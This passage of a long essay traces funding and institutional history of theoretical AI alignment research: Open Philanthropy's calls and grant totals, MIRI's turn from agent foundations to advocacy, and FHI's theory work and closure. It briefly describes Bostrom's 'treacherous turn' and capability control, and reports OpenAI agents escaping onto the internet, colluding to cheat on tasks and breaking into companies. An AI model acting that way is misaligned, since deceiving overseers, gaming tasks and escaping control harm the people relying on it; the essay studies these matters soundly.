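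Open Philanthropy listed agent foundations under a daggered area, "Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI". It said it might fund research on what agents are, how to identify them, and which superintelligent minds would be reflectively stable. The last question is roughly MIRI's old one about goals that survive self-modification. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for this area because such work had an intellectual appeal "out of proportion to its tractability", and because its staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from useless ones.

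| Kind of work | 2021 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Provoking, catching and preventing misbehaviour | Invited, mainly as measurement of risks | Six starred areas, among others |
| Interpretability and transparency | Invited | One starred area, five unmarked, one discouraged |
| Mathematical study of neural networks | No direction of its own | One starred area, one unmarked |
| The nature of agents and stable goals | No direction of its own | Discouraged |
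| New plans for aligning superintelligence | No direction of its own | Discouraged |

The high bar is surprising because Open Philanthropy agreed with theorists about what superintelligence would require. It expected many current techniques to break down once AI could completely outsmart people. It doubted that the remaining barriers were straightforward engineering and called for "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave. Its staff compared such a theory to those that let people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets.

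In 2025 the field's largest philanthropic funder still thought people would need something like an explanation before they could trust a superhuman system. It had given up on one way to look for that explanation, or at least doubted that it could fund it well. It also warned that its list of research areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew and wasn't a ranking of importance. A newcomer choosing a career could easily miss that warning and notice only the stars and daggers on the list.

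### Counting grants and people

The best-known figure for the tilt towards empirical work comes from a count posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2024. By that count, Open Philanthropy's public database listed $28 million in technical safety grants for the year so far, 68 percent of it for evaluations and benchmarks. That left about $9 million, little more than half of what the deep learning call had paid out in 2022, for everything else, including theory, interpretability and other experimental work.

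Much of this may come from a single funding effort. Open Philanthropy says it spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on better benchmarks for AI agents. Some of these benchmarks measure whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or create a pandemic. Governments can use such tests to judge how dangerous a model might be, but the tests don't align it, so not all of the 68 percent went to rivals of agent foundations.

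The count also missed grants from the last months of the year and most grants that Open Philanthropy recommended to donors other than Good Ventures, which its database generally leaves out. Those donors supplied about 15 percent of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed that year, across all causes. Grants to training programmes are also hard to sort by subject, because the students might go on to prove theorems or run experiments.

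Other totals for the same funder and year are much larger. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding in 2024 at $63.6 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million, including security and efforts to bring people into the field. Any claim about theory's share depends heavily on which total is used. MIRI's 2020 grant averaged $3.85 million a year, which would be 14 percent of the smallest total, 6 percent of the middle one and 2 percent of the largest.

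Counting people instead of money avoids some of these problems. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical AI safety every year, estimated in 2025 that more than 500 people were working on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a trained model until its output improves. Most of them work at AI companies, so philanthropists don't pay their salaries. The table gives the review's estimates for some smaller agendas.

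| Research agenda | People | Papers and posts listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering neural networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, which splits a network's activity into simpler features | 50–100 | 44 |
| AI control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Asymptotic guarantees, proofs about safety methods given enough resources | 5–10 | 4 |
| Natural abstractions, a theory of how minds form concepts | 1–10 | 10 |
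| Tiling agents, which preserve their properties in their successors | 1–10 | 4 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 | 6 |
| Agent foundations | No estimate | 10 |

The review lists nine theory agendas and estimates headcounts for eight of them, which total between 14 and 73 people. Even the upper figure is about a seventh of the number working on iterative alignment. The estimates are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. The reviewers also warn that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", so it could easily miss a theorist who spent the year trying to resolve a confusion about counterfactuals.

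Staffing at safety organizations followed the same pattern. They had about 300 technical staff in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, but only about eight of the 600 worked at groups devoted to agent foundations. These figures leave out many university researchers, including some theorists.

### The other funders

Theorists whom Open Philanthropy turned down could apply to a few other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). SFF has distributed money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, since 2019. LTFF makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. Its grants could support mathematicians who had no university post and no organization, as was the case for many people in agent foundations.

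The overview puts 2024 grants for AI safety at $13.2 million for SFF and $4 million for LTFF, so Open Philanthropy supplied nearly four-fifths of the three funders' combined total. LTFF wasn't fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which provided about half of its money.

In 2022 theorists briefly had the prospect of another large funder, the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched in February. The fund shut in November when FTX collapsed. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts the loss at several hundred million dollars a year compared with what people had expected, across all the causes the fund supported. Most of this money had never arrived, so the main loss was jobs and projects that were never created. The grants on record may also overstate what people received, because FTX may have left many unpaid.

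Nobody knows how much of the money would have gone to theory, and FTX's staff might also have preferred experiments. But the fund would have been a second large funder evaluating theorists' work, and its collapse left them more dependent on Open Philanthropy's opinion. It also left smaller funds with more applicants than they could support. By September 2023, LTFF had a shortfall of about $450,000 a month.

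Small funders could still make a difference. In August 2023, Manifund, a platform that gives individuals budgets to grant at their discretion, provided $143,000 to start Timaeus, which studies how structure develops in neural networks during training. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organization that won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. But Timaeus worked on the mathematics of deep learning, and its founders could test their ideas on real networks from the start.

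SFF didn't grow with the field. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives SFF's 2025 total as $35 million in 89 grants, and SFF planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Tallinn's stated priorities now include many ways of restricting AI, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Someone who wanted to work on the theory of agents could no longer assume that Tallinn's money was meant for people like them.

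### Good Ventures withdraws from some areas

In 2024 Good Ventures, which supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants. It didn't publish a full list at the time, but people affected by the change mentioned work on wild animal and invertebrate welfare and on whether AI systems could have moral standing. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, said the policy amounted to a blacklist of the rationalist community, the loose network of writers and researchers that formed around Yudkowsky's work.

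Dustin Moskovitz defended the decision in a long public discussion. He said he thought the abandoned areas were valuable in expectation, but that some of them harmed the wider movement. Research on digital minds, for instance, might lead people to think that AI safety worries were about conscious machines, as in the *Terminator* films. He also disliked finding that he had paid for a platform for people he loathed. He later objected that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because defending unusual grants also used up his attention, energy and political influence.

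Habryka answered that the movement would lose more from this than it saved. He thought talented people and other donors had joined because the community was willing to follow strange arguments to their conclusions, and he gave MIRI, FHI and research on decision theory as examples of what had attracted them. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's report that the decision had a chilling effect on people at Open Philanthropy, and said he hadn't intended one.

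This is some of the clearest evidence that reputation affected funding, because the main donor said so and didn't claim the work was bad. But agent foundations wasn't among the areas people named. The withdrawal also came too late to explain why developers and most researchers had stopped asking for a theory, since Open Philanthropy had left theory out of its call three years earlier. Theorists probably suffered indirectly, because the forums, venues and fellowships they shared with other rationalists lost funding.

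Some of the restrictions have since loosened. In October 2025 Good Ventures said it would again consider work on digital minds and, case by case, some research on humanity's long-term prospects. Coefficient Giving also depends less on Good Ventures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization more than doubled the money it directed from other donors that year, to over $200 million.

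### Why funders preferred experiments

Funders favored experimental work mainly because it gave them feedback. When a method fails, the experimenter and the funder usually find out within months. In its guide to the 2025 call, Open Philanthropy complained that progress in understanding agency had been extremely difficult and "divorced from real-world AI systems", though it acknowledged that this was partly because the powerful systems being studied didn't exist yet. It asked theorists to test their ideas on toy models, and then on real language models as early as possible.

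Experiments are also easier for a funder to judge, as Open Philanthropy implied when it doubted its own expertise. It had already found, in its long 2016 review of MIRI, that theory could be hard to assess.

The supply of researchers also pushed funding toward empirical work. Open Philanthropy encouraged applications from people who had barely thought about its topics, and it had seen many researchers move into safety and do valuable work. A machine learning researcher can start testing jailbreaks fairly quickly. For work on agency, though, Open Philanthropy wanted a strong record of progress on philosophically difficult problems, which few people have.

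The last reason was relevance to language models. Open Philanthropy thought AI might automate most knowledge work within a few years, so it accepted only projects that studied these models or could plausibly apply to them. Other funders had a similar focus. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers grants that can reach $5 million or more for research on the risks of frontier systems.

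Critics reply that these reasons favor whatever is easy to fund. One argues that Open Philanthropy seems to be relying on a plan to align near-human AI well enough that it can solve the rest of the problem. Aligning the near-human AI suits academics, who can make measurable progress without understanding the whole problem. But someone must then ask the AI a precise enough question and recognize a good answer, and the critic thinks this requires mathematics and philosophy that hardly anyone is paid to do. The critic also says promising people take jobs they consider pointless because those are the jobs on offer, and mentions two who burned out.

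Two cases of burnout are weak evidence that funders gave theory too little money, but the argument about the plan is stronger. Computer-checked proofs have made it easier to trust AI's answers in mathematics, though they don't help much here, because a proof checker can't determine whether a theorem about "corrigible" agents captures what people meant by the word. Open Philanthropy had itself listed a version of this problem, when humans could verify alignment research done by AI, among the questions it wanted people to think about, and had marked it with the same dagger as agency.

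Coefficient Giving's lack of expertise is a weaker excuse than its worry about feedback. The bulletin estimates that it has 70 people working on AI safety, so it could have hired a few who understood agent foundations. It is less certain that this would have led to more grants, because Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, turned down the larger grant to MIRI in 2016 even though Christiano was advising it.

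### A smaller share of much more money

In a fast-growing field, a group's share of funding can shrink even if its budget doesn't. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. A theory group that kept receiving MIRI's average of $3.85 million a year from 2020 would have received the equivalent of 2.3 percent of Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2024, 1.1 percent in 2025 and less than 0.4 percent in 2026.

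Most of the evidence about theory's decline shows that its share of the field shrank as new money trained and hired people who had never worked on agent foundations. That evidence doesn't support the word "starved", which suggests that theorists had less funding than before. To show that, critics would need a yearly count of theory grants that used the same definition of theory throughout. The available totals use different definitions and often combine theory with other work.

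FTX's grants disappeared, LTFF struggled to pay for independent researchers, and Good Ventures stopped supporting parts of the community where many theorists worked. But by 2026, total funding for mathematical work on alignment was probably higher than ever. Resolution's $160 million, for what Coefficient Giving calls rigorous alignment research, is about eleven times the total of MIRI's four grants from Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with its founder, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman.

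Agent foundations in MIRI's sense lost people outright. The largest loss came when MIRI closed its own team of about ten.

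## Why MIRI gave up research as its main work

MIRI stopped treating agent foundations as its main work long before it closed the team. From 2017 to 2020 it prioritised a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions, while the agent foundations team continued its work. MIRI's leaders gave up on the two programmes at different times, and the failure of the engineering-heavy one is weak evidence about agent foundations.

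### A private failure

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep its research results private by default, because its staff feared that publishing them could help other people build superintelligent AI sooner. This fear fit MIRI's view of its work, since anyone who understood how an ideal agent should reason might use that knowledge to make agents more capable without making them safer. But private results attract few supporters, because students can't build on theorems they have never seen and funders can't send them to reviewers, as Open Philanthropy had done with MIRI's papers in 2016.

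In December 2020 Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He described MIRI as regrouping and looking for plans that might still work. Outsiders had little chance to check this judgement, and couldn't tell whether the idea was bad or MIRI had carried it out badly. The programme was also heavy on engineering, so anyone citing its failure against theory-first criteria would have to explain why it was a fair test of them.

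Around the end of 2025, a MIRI employee discussed the organization's past projects with a sceptical reader on a forum. Speaking personally, the employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The employee also said that a separate, ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Employees tend to speak well of their organization's past, but this one was willing to call a large project a failure.

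A reader had asked for a list of MIRI's recent projects, with their costs and results. An employee answered that people overestimate how much MIRI withholds out of fear of speeding up AI. The employee said MIRI mainly wants the freedom to try unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without having to justify each one exhaustively. An organization that works like this depends on donors who already trust its judgement. If its leaders lose faith in a project, few outsiders know enough to argue for keeping it.

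### Two bleak years

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for more promising plans and supported agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. It also helped set up a shared office for other groups, including Redwood Research, which runs safety experiments on language models. Although MIRI was the best-known theory organization and still doubted that most of the field was working on the right problems, it often encouraged researchers and engineers who didn't fit its own narrow requirements to apply to Redwood.

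The public writing of MIRI's leaders became very gloomy. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone" and could only hope for a miracle that contradicted some part of his picture of the world. On April 1, 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He began the post by saying it was obvious that humanity wouldn't solve alignment, or even try very hard. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the April Fools' Day post only "ostensibly" a joke.

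Yudkowsky argued in the post that getting people to listen wouldn't be enough, because even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He thought better research and louder warnings might at least let humanity die with a little more dignity.

An agreement that bound every developer would stop Facebook too. MIRI had considered one, but it seemed so obviously hard to negotiate and enforce that, until about 2023, MIRI had much more hope that some technical advance in alignment would keep dangerous AI from spreading.

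### The strategy of January 2024

During 2023, MIRI decided that research should no longer be its main work. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, set out three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, communication with a broad audience, and research. He expected the first two to take priority over research.

Bourgon's first reason was that alignment research had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that people understood far too little about aligning smarter-than-human systems. He thought most other alignment researchers were either working on questions that missed the main difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. MIRI's turn from theory therefore didn't come from a belief that experimenters had found a better method.

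The second reason was time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that people could build world-destroying AI with few or no new algorithms. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, MIRI's researchers expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a median of nine years. (The mean was 14.6 years, but one person had answered 52.) In his *Time* article that March, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. If safety needs 30 years and AGI arrives in nine, researchers have to work more than three times as fast as Yudkowsky expected, or somebody has to slow AI development.

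The third reason was that people had started to listen to warnings about AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* reports that Yudkowsky's article was the most viewed page on *Time*'s website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in machine learning, had publicly warned about the dangers of AI. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

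MIRI still thought its policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to succeed than any other plan it knew of. None of its three reasons implies that people could safely build superintelligence without understanding it, though the first counts against MIRI's own attempts to gain that understanding.

Yudkowsky and Soares had become more pessimistic about research than the organization's official strategy required. They thought people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. People should first make themselves smarter, perhaps by uploading human minds to computers, and then work on alignment. Other staff had varying degrees of hope in this idea. The plan still requires understanding, but it sets the standard so high that nobody now alive is expected to meet it, so it is also hard to see why anyone should pay a theorist to try today.

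### A dissent inside MIRI

Bourgon's update included a dissent from the new strategy. The dissenter agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought it had a greater advantage over other organizations in research. Regulators needed to know how to measure whether a system was safe enough, and the dissenter thought MIRI should help answer that question for at least the next year or two. The dissenter also expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a consensus among scientists than from regulation in the next one to three years.

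The dissenter defended theory only in part, and wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and to use its experience in agent foundations to write theoretical frameworks for safety standards. So even the published case for more research was mainly for research that regulators and companies could soon use. MIRI would have worked on the 2014 agenda's problems, such as how an agent can trust a smarter successor, only where they contributed to that research.

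Many readers on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the new strategy. One reader who disagreed with it predicted that MIRI would probably gain little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from doing technical research. The discouraging effect is plausible, because newcomers had reason to listen when an organization that had worked on alignment for two decades told them there wasn't time to solve it.

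### The agent foundations team leaves

The agent foundations team left MIRI five months later. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) announced the separation and described MIRI's plan to persuade policymakers and the public that they urgently needed to shut down frontier AI development. MIRI's leaders had considered changing what the team worked on. They had also considered fiscal sponsorship, in which MIRI would have handled the administration for an independent group with its own restricted funding. They chose a complete separation instead.

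One reader asked why an organization that wanted to pause AI wouldn't sponsor the research that the pause was for, and how Scott Garrabrant, lead author of *Logical Induction*, and Abram Demski were "going to eat". A MIRI staff member replied that the leaders, taken together, didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it. MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, and the staff member thought it was good on balance that the agent foundations team's work existed.

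So MIRI's leaders lost confidence in a method but still wanted the understanding it was supposed to provide. This fits the mixed explanation, which predicts that defenders will give up the method and keep the criterion. It fits the simpler claim about lost standing less well, because no outside funder made the decision. But the researchers did lose standing, since they lost their salaries, their shared employer and their connection to a well-known name.

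Another reader had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, because the research might be critical and people should have it ready in case AI systems became able to help with it. After talking to the team, the reader decided not to publish the letter. It seemed healthier for the agent foundations researchers to work independently, where they could raise their own money and set their own agenda, than to stay in an organization that had little hope for their work.

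An AI-assisted research window looks more realistic now than it did then. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) notes that by June 2026 an OpenAI model had solved a very well-known open problem in mathematics. Such a system can be useful to theorists who have defined their problems clearly, but less so to those still working out which definitions they need, and much of agent foundations was at that stage.

The new home didn't appear as hoped. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little. One of its organizers still expected individuals to apply for money separately. The researchers also had no agreed leader or agenda, though some supporters thought this suited such exploratory work and that forcing people to converge would do harm.

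Some of the research continued after MIRI stopped supporting it, including Demski's work on when an agent can trust its successor. But a student who wanted to work on it could no longer apply to a permanent team at MIRI.

### Whether MIRI could have afforded theory

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and it received major financial support in those same two years, according to its status update from the end of 2024. A shortage of money therefore doesn't seem to have forced the change. MIRI hadn't needed a fundraiser since 2019, partly because of that support and partly because it was doing less research. MIRI (2025), its first fundraising appeal since then, gives later figures.

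| Year | Spending | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | MIRI receives major donations and has its largest team. In December Soares announces that the 2017 push has largely failed. |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | More major donations arrived in 2021. MIRI has scaled back its research. |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | The agent foundations team leaves. MIRI expects to end the year with $16 million in reserve. |
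| 2025 | $7.1 million (approximate) | MIRI promotes its leaders' book and expects to end the year with $10 million in reserve before new donations. |
| 2026 | $8 million (median projection) | A fundraiser from the previous December and two large gifts add $16.3 million. |

MIRI's spending peaked in the year Soares declared the failure, then fell because MIRI had less research it wanted to pay for. When the team left, MIRI was on course to end the year with enough money for just over two more years.

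Money could still have had a small influence on the decision, since MIRI tries to keep at least two years of spending in reserve and was about to hire communications and policy staff. Its 2026 budget includes about $2 million in staff costs for outreach, and it had roughly seven communications employees when it made that budget, so each costs at most about $290,000 a year. At that rate, ten theorists would have added nearly $3 million to the $6.5 million to $7 million that MIRI expected to spend in 2025, and the reserve would have lasted about 20 months. That is only about four months short of MIRI's target, and the leaders could have asked donors to make up the difference. They ran no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025, so nobody found out whether donors would have paid to keep the team.

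MIRI took a financial risk by moving to advocacy, which makes it less likely that it moved because it expected to raise more money. In its update at the end of 2024, after the change, MIRI said support might be easier to find because the case for not building superintelligence is simpler and less technical than the case for its old research. But it considered it equally possible that support would be harder to find, and it didn't know how many of the people who had funded its research in 2019 would pay for policy work.

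The risk turned out well financially. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fundraiser fell short of its $6 million target but was still MIRI's largest. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Altogether, MIRI roughly tripled its reserves.

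Moskovitz's gift was larger than any of the four grants that Open Philanthropy had made to MIRI when research was its main work. Two years earlier, his foundation had withdrawn from several areas close to the rationalist community, partly because of their effect on its reputation. MIRI had evidently kept or regained its standing with at least one very large donor after it stopped being a theory organization. Many smaller donors stayed too, since previous donors provided 62 percent of the individual donations in the December fundraiser. MIRI's standing was now separate from the theorists' standing, and donations to MIRI no longer funded agent foundations.

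MIRI's 2026 budget assigns $2.3 million to "Research", but that category is largely AI governance work. MIRI says it continues to support only a small amount of technical alignment research of its own.

### A research goal becomes a condition

MIRI still demanded understanding, but now as a condition for ending an international halt. The halt Bourgon proposed in 2024 would last until humanity's knowledge of smarter-than-human AI, and its "justified confidence" in that knowledge, had changed drastically. People would also have to be able to keep such systems out of the hands of malicious or careless users.

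The new condition combines MIRI's old demands for explanation and justified confidence. It doesn't require proof, and Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that by safety he meant only "not killing literally everyone", not perfect safety.

The demand would have much more force as a condition in an international agreement than it had as a research goal. When MIRI was publishing theorems, the demand applied mainly to people who accepted MIRI's arguments, and a company that thought experiments were enough could ignore the 2014 agenda. Under an agreement, a government could enforce the demand even on a company that disagreed with it.

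The condition is also much vaguer than the agenda was. Soares and Fallenstein had listed specific problems, such as logical uncertainty and the shutdown button, and other researchers could judge whether a result solved one of them. The 2024 strategy requires only that understanding change drastically, without specifying what people would need to understand or who would decide that they did. An experimenter could in principle satisfy the condition without any theory of ideal agents. Bourgon admitted that regulators might find it hard to tell when AI development could safely go ahead. He said an advantage of Soares's plan to enhance human intelligence was that its success would be much easier to recognize.

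MIRI's policy researchers have said more about how to stop frontier AI work than about when to resume it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* sets out a research agenda around four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. It favours building an "Off Switch" first and halting frontier AI work later. MIRI's theorists had used a switch as a test of whether an agent would accept correction, but here the term refers to the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI worldwide. Governments might need to monitor computer chips, for example, but they wouldn't need a theory of the agent's motives, because they would stop people from building the agent.

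In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose terms for such a halt. It would last until AI development can proceed without certain risks, including extinction caused by misaligned AI, conflict between countries and deliberate misuse. A complete theory of alignment wouldn't remove the risks of conflict or misuse. The full condition is therefore harder to meet than MIRI's old criterion, although it gives alignment researchers a less definite problem to solve.

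### The book and the year after it

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which brought the argument to a general audience. Its central claim is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". That last phrase retains the old criterion. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), an introduction that MIRI first put on its own website, places almost the same condition on its prediction of extinction. Both texts leave open that people who understood AI far better could build such a system and survive.

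The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and MIRI reported that several members of Congress said it had affected their thinking. Reviewers disagreed sharply. In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but significantly less coherent. As it had expected, MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned. The money went toward spreading a conclusion that MIRI's research was originally meant to make unnecessary.

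A year after publication, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) reviewed events in an essay also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. (So8res is Soares's name on LessWrong.) Their account of the year mostly covers what real systems did. They recall the hacking ability that Anthropic discovered in its Mythos model, and the OpenAI agents that got onto the internet, worked together to cheat on tasks and broke into other companies.

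A single serious failure can show that a method of building AI isn't safe, even if successful tests can't show that it is. MIRI can therefore use incidents like these to argue for a halt, despite its distrust of testing, and still refuse to accept good behaviour as a reason to end one. A critic could fairly ask what observation would persuade MIRI that it was safe to proceed. That question is hard to answer because MIRI's condition is vague.

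Other people now call for pauses too, with different conditions for ending them. In March 2026 Soares planned to speak at a march in San Francisco whose organizers asked Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to commit to pausing if every other major developer did the same, according to MIRI (2026). In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development so that society and alignment research could keep up. A pause on those terms might end after a modest advance in existing methods. MIRI wants a drastic change in what people understand, and it thinks existing methods are nowhere near providing that.

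In November 2026 MIRI launched a public campaign against superintelligence, with a video that it planned to show in cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, a short review on LessWrong, rcc (2026) supported the campaign but complained that neither the video nor the website defined superintelligence, and that the video gave no argument for why superintelligence would threaten everything people love. A viewer could finish the video wanting to stop superintelligence without having heard what MIRI thinks people would need to understand before building it.

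## Why the Future of Humanity Institute closed

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024, two months before MIRI announced that its agent foundations team was leaving. MIRI's leaders had lost hope in their theorists' work, but Oxford's public statements about FHI do not criticize its alignment research. FHI may therefore be the closest example of theorists losing an institution without anyone judging their theory.

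### *Superintelligence* and the control problem

FHI worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement in its first years, and AI became a main subject partly by accident. Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and that its chapter on AI kept growing. The chapter became *Superintelligence*. While Bostrom was writing it, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to do technical research on AI safety.

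Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is largely about how people could control what a superintelligence does, which he calls the control problem. He sorts the possible solutions into two groups. Capability control limits what the machine can do, for example by isolating it or installing tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection gives the machine goals that make such limits unnecessary. Bostrom thought capability control could only help for a while, because a much smarter machine would probably get around it. He therefore thought a lasting solution had to deal with the machine's goals.

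That leads to what Bostrom calls the value-loading problem, which is how to give a machine a human value that it will pursue. If programmers tell a superintelligence to make people smile, it might paralyse their faces into smiles. It could understand that the programmers meant something else and still carry on, because its goal is only to produce smiles. Bostrom also warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and stops once nobody can correct it. Like MIRI, he concluded that people needed to solve the value-loading problem before they built the machine.

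### Learning values from people who make mistakes

If nobody can write human values down, a machine might learn them by watching what people do. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann identified a basic obstacle to this in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). People make mistakes, so the machine has to use the same behaviour to work out both what a person wants and how that person goes wrong.

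Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, mistakes included. The machine sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair with p(R) = π. Suppose it watches a chess player give away a queen and lose. The player may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play superbly, or have no preference and move out of habit. There is a version of each of these explanations that fits any behaviour whatever:

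| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Always picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores rewards and follows π | 0 for everything |

These explanations agree about every move in every position, so watching more games can't rule any of them out. A scientist with several theories that fit the data would usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help either, if the simplicity of an explanation means the length of the shortest computer program for it:

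1. Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces π.
2. Any pair that fits can be turned into a program for π, by running the planner on the reward function. So no pair can be much shorter than K.
3. Given the shortest program for π, a few extra lines are enough to write any of the pairs in the table. So each of those pairs is only slightly longer than K.
4. The false explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. The true one is probably longer, because it has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes the person makes.

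A machine that learns values from human behaviour needs assumptions about human error that the behaviour itself can't supply. Anyone proposing such a machine has to state and defend those assumptions, because collecting more data can't replace them. This kind of demand is typical of theory-first research.

The practical importance of this is less clear. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's judgements, it in effect assumed that raters mostly choose the answers they really prefer. That assumption seems reasonable for a chatbot. The theorem shows only that the ratings alone can't confirm it, not that it does any harm. The argument also applies to non-human agents, so a developer who tries to infer an AI model's goals from its behaviour has the same problem.

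### A standard that an ordinary algorithm could meet

Other FHI theory was much closer to working systems. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind asked whether a learning agent would start avoiding situations where people tend to interrupt it. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 6 for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for going out to fetch one. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone makes the robot come back inside and it gets nothing.

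Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, bases the value of going out on what actually happens next. That value averages 5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, and the interruptions have changed what it is trying to do. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, bases the value of going out on the best action available afterwards. That value is still 10, so the robot keeps going out and the interruptions don't affect its preferences.

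Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states and that the agent keeps trying every action forever. It doesn't cover MIRI's condition that an agent build only successors that also obey. But the standard is exact, and an engineer could use it to choose between two existing algorithms. MIRI's critics at Open Philanthropy had asked for roughly this kind of usefulness.

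FHI's researchers didn't agree on one standard for alignment. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that people could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from a collection of services, with little need for an agent that has its own goals. If he was right, much of the control problem might never arise. Others at FHI did experiments, and Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* counts the institute's researchers among the first to do empirical alignment work. It mentions a test of AI truthfulness that Owain Evans helped create and that major developers still use.

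### From the largest grant to the last contract

FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had to approve its hiring and handle its money. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) gives the fullest account of how their relationship broke down. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom shielded his staff from academic chores and, by all accounts, spent little time on his relations with the faculty.

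Money made the mismatch between FHI and the faculty worse. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. FHI grew to about 40 people, more than the faculty had, and most of them weren't philosophers. Staff complained that administration was too slow for their work. One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The faculty had complaints too. FHI's staff travelled without filing risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying the monthly charges on a visitor's SIM card.

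In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money, although FHI later negotiated occasional exceptions. FHI was well known and still had money. Sandberg writes that a large part of the £13.3 million went unspent because the faculty first had too little administrative capacity to hire people and then froze hiring.

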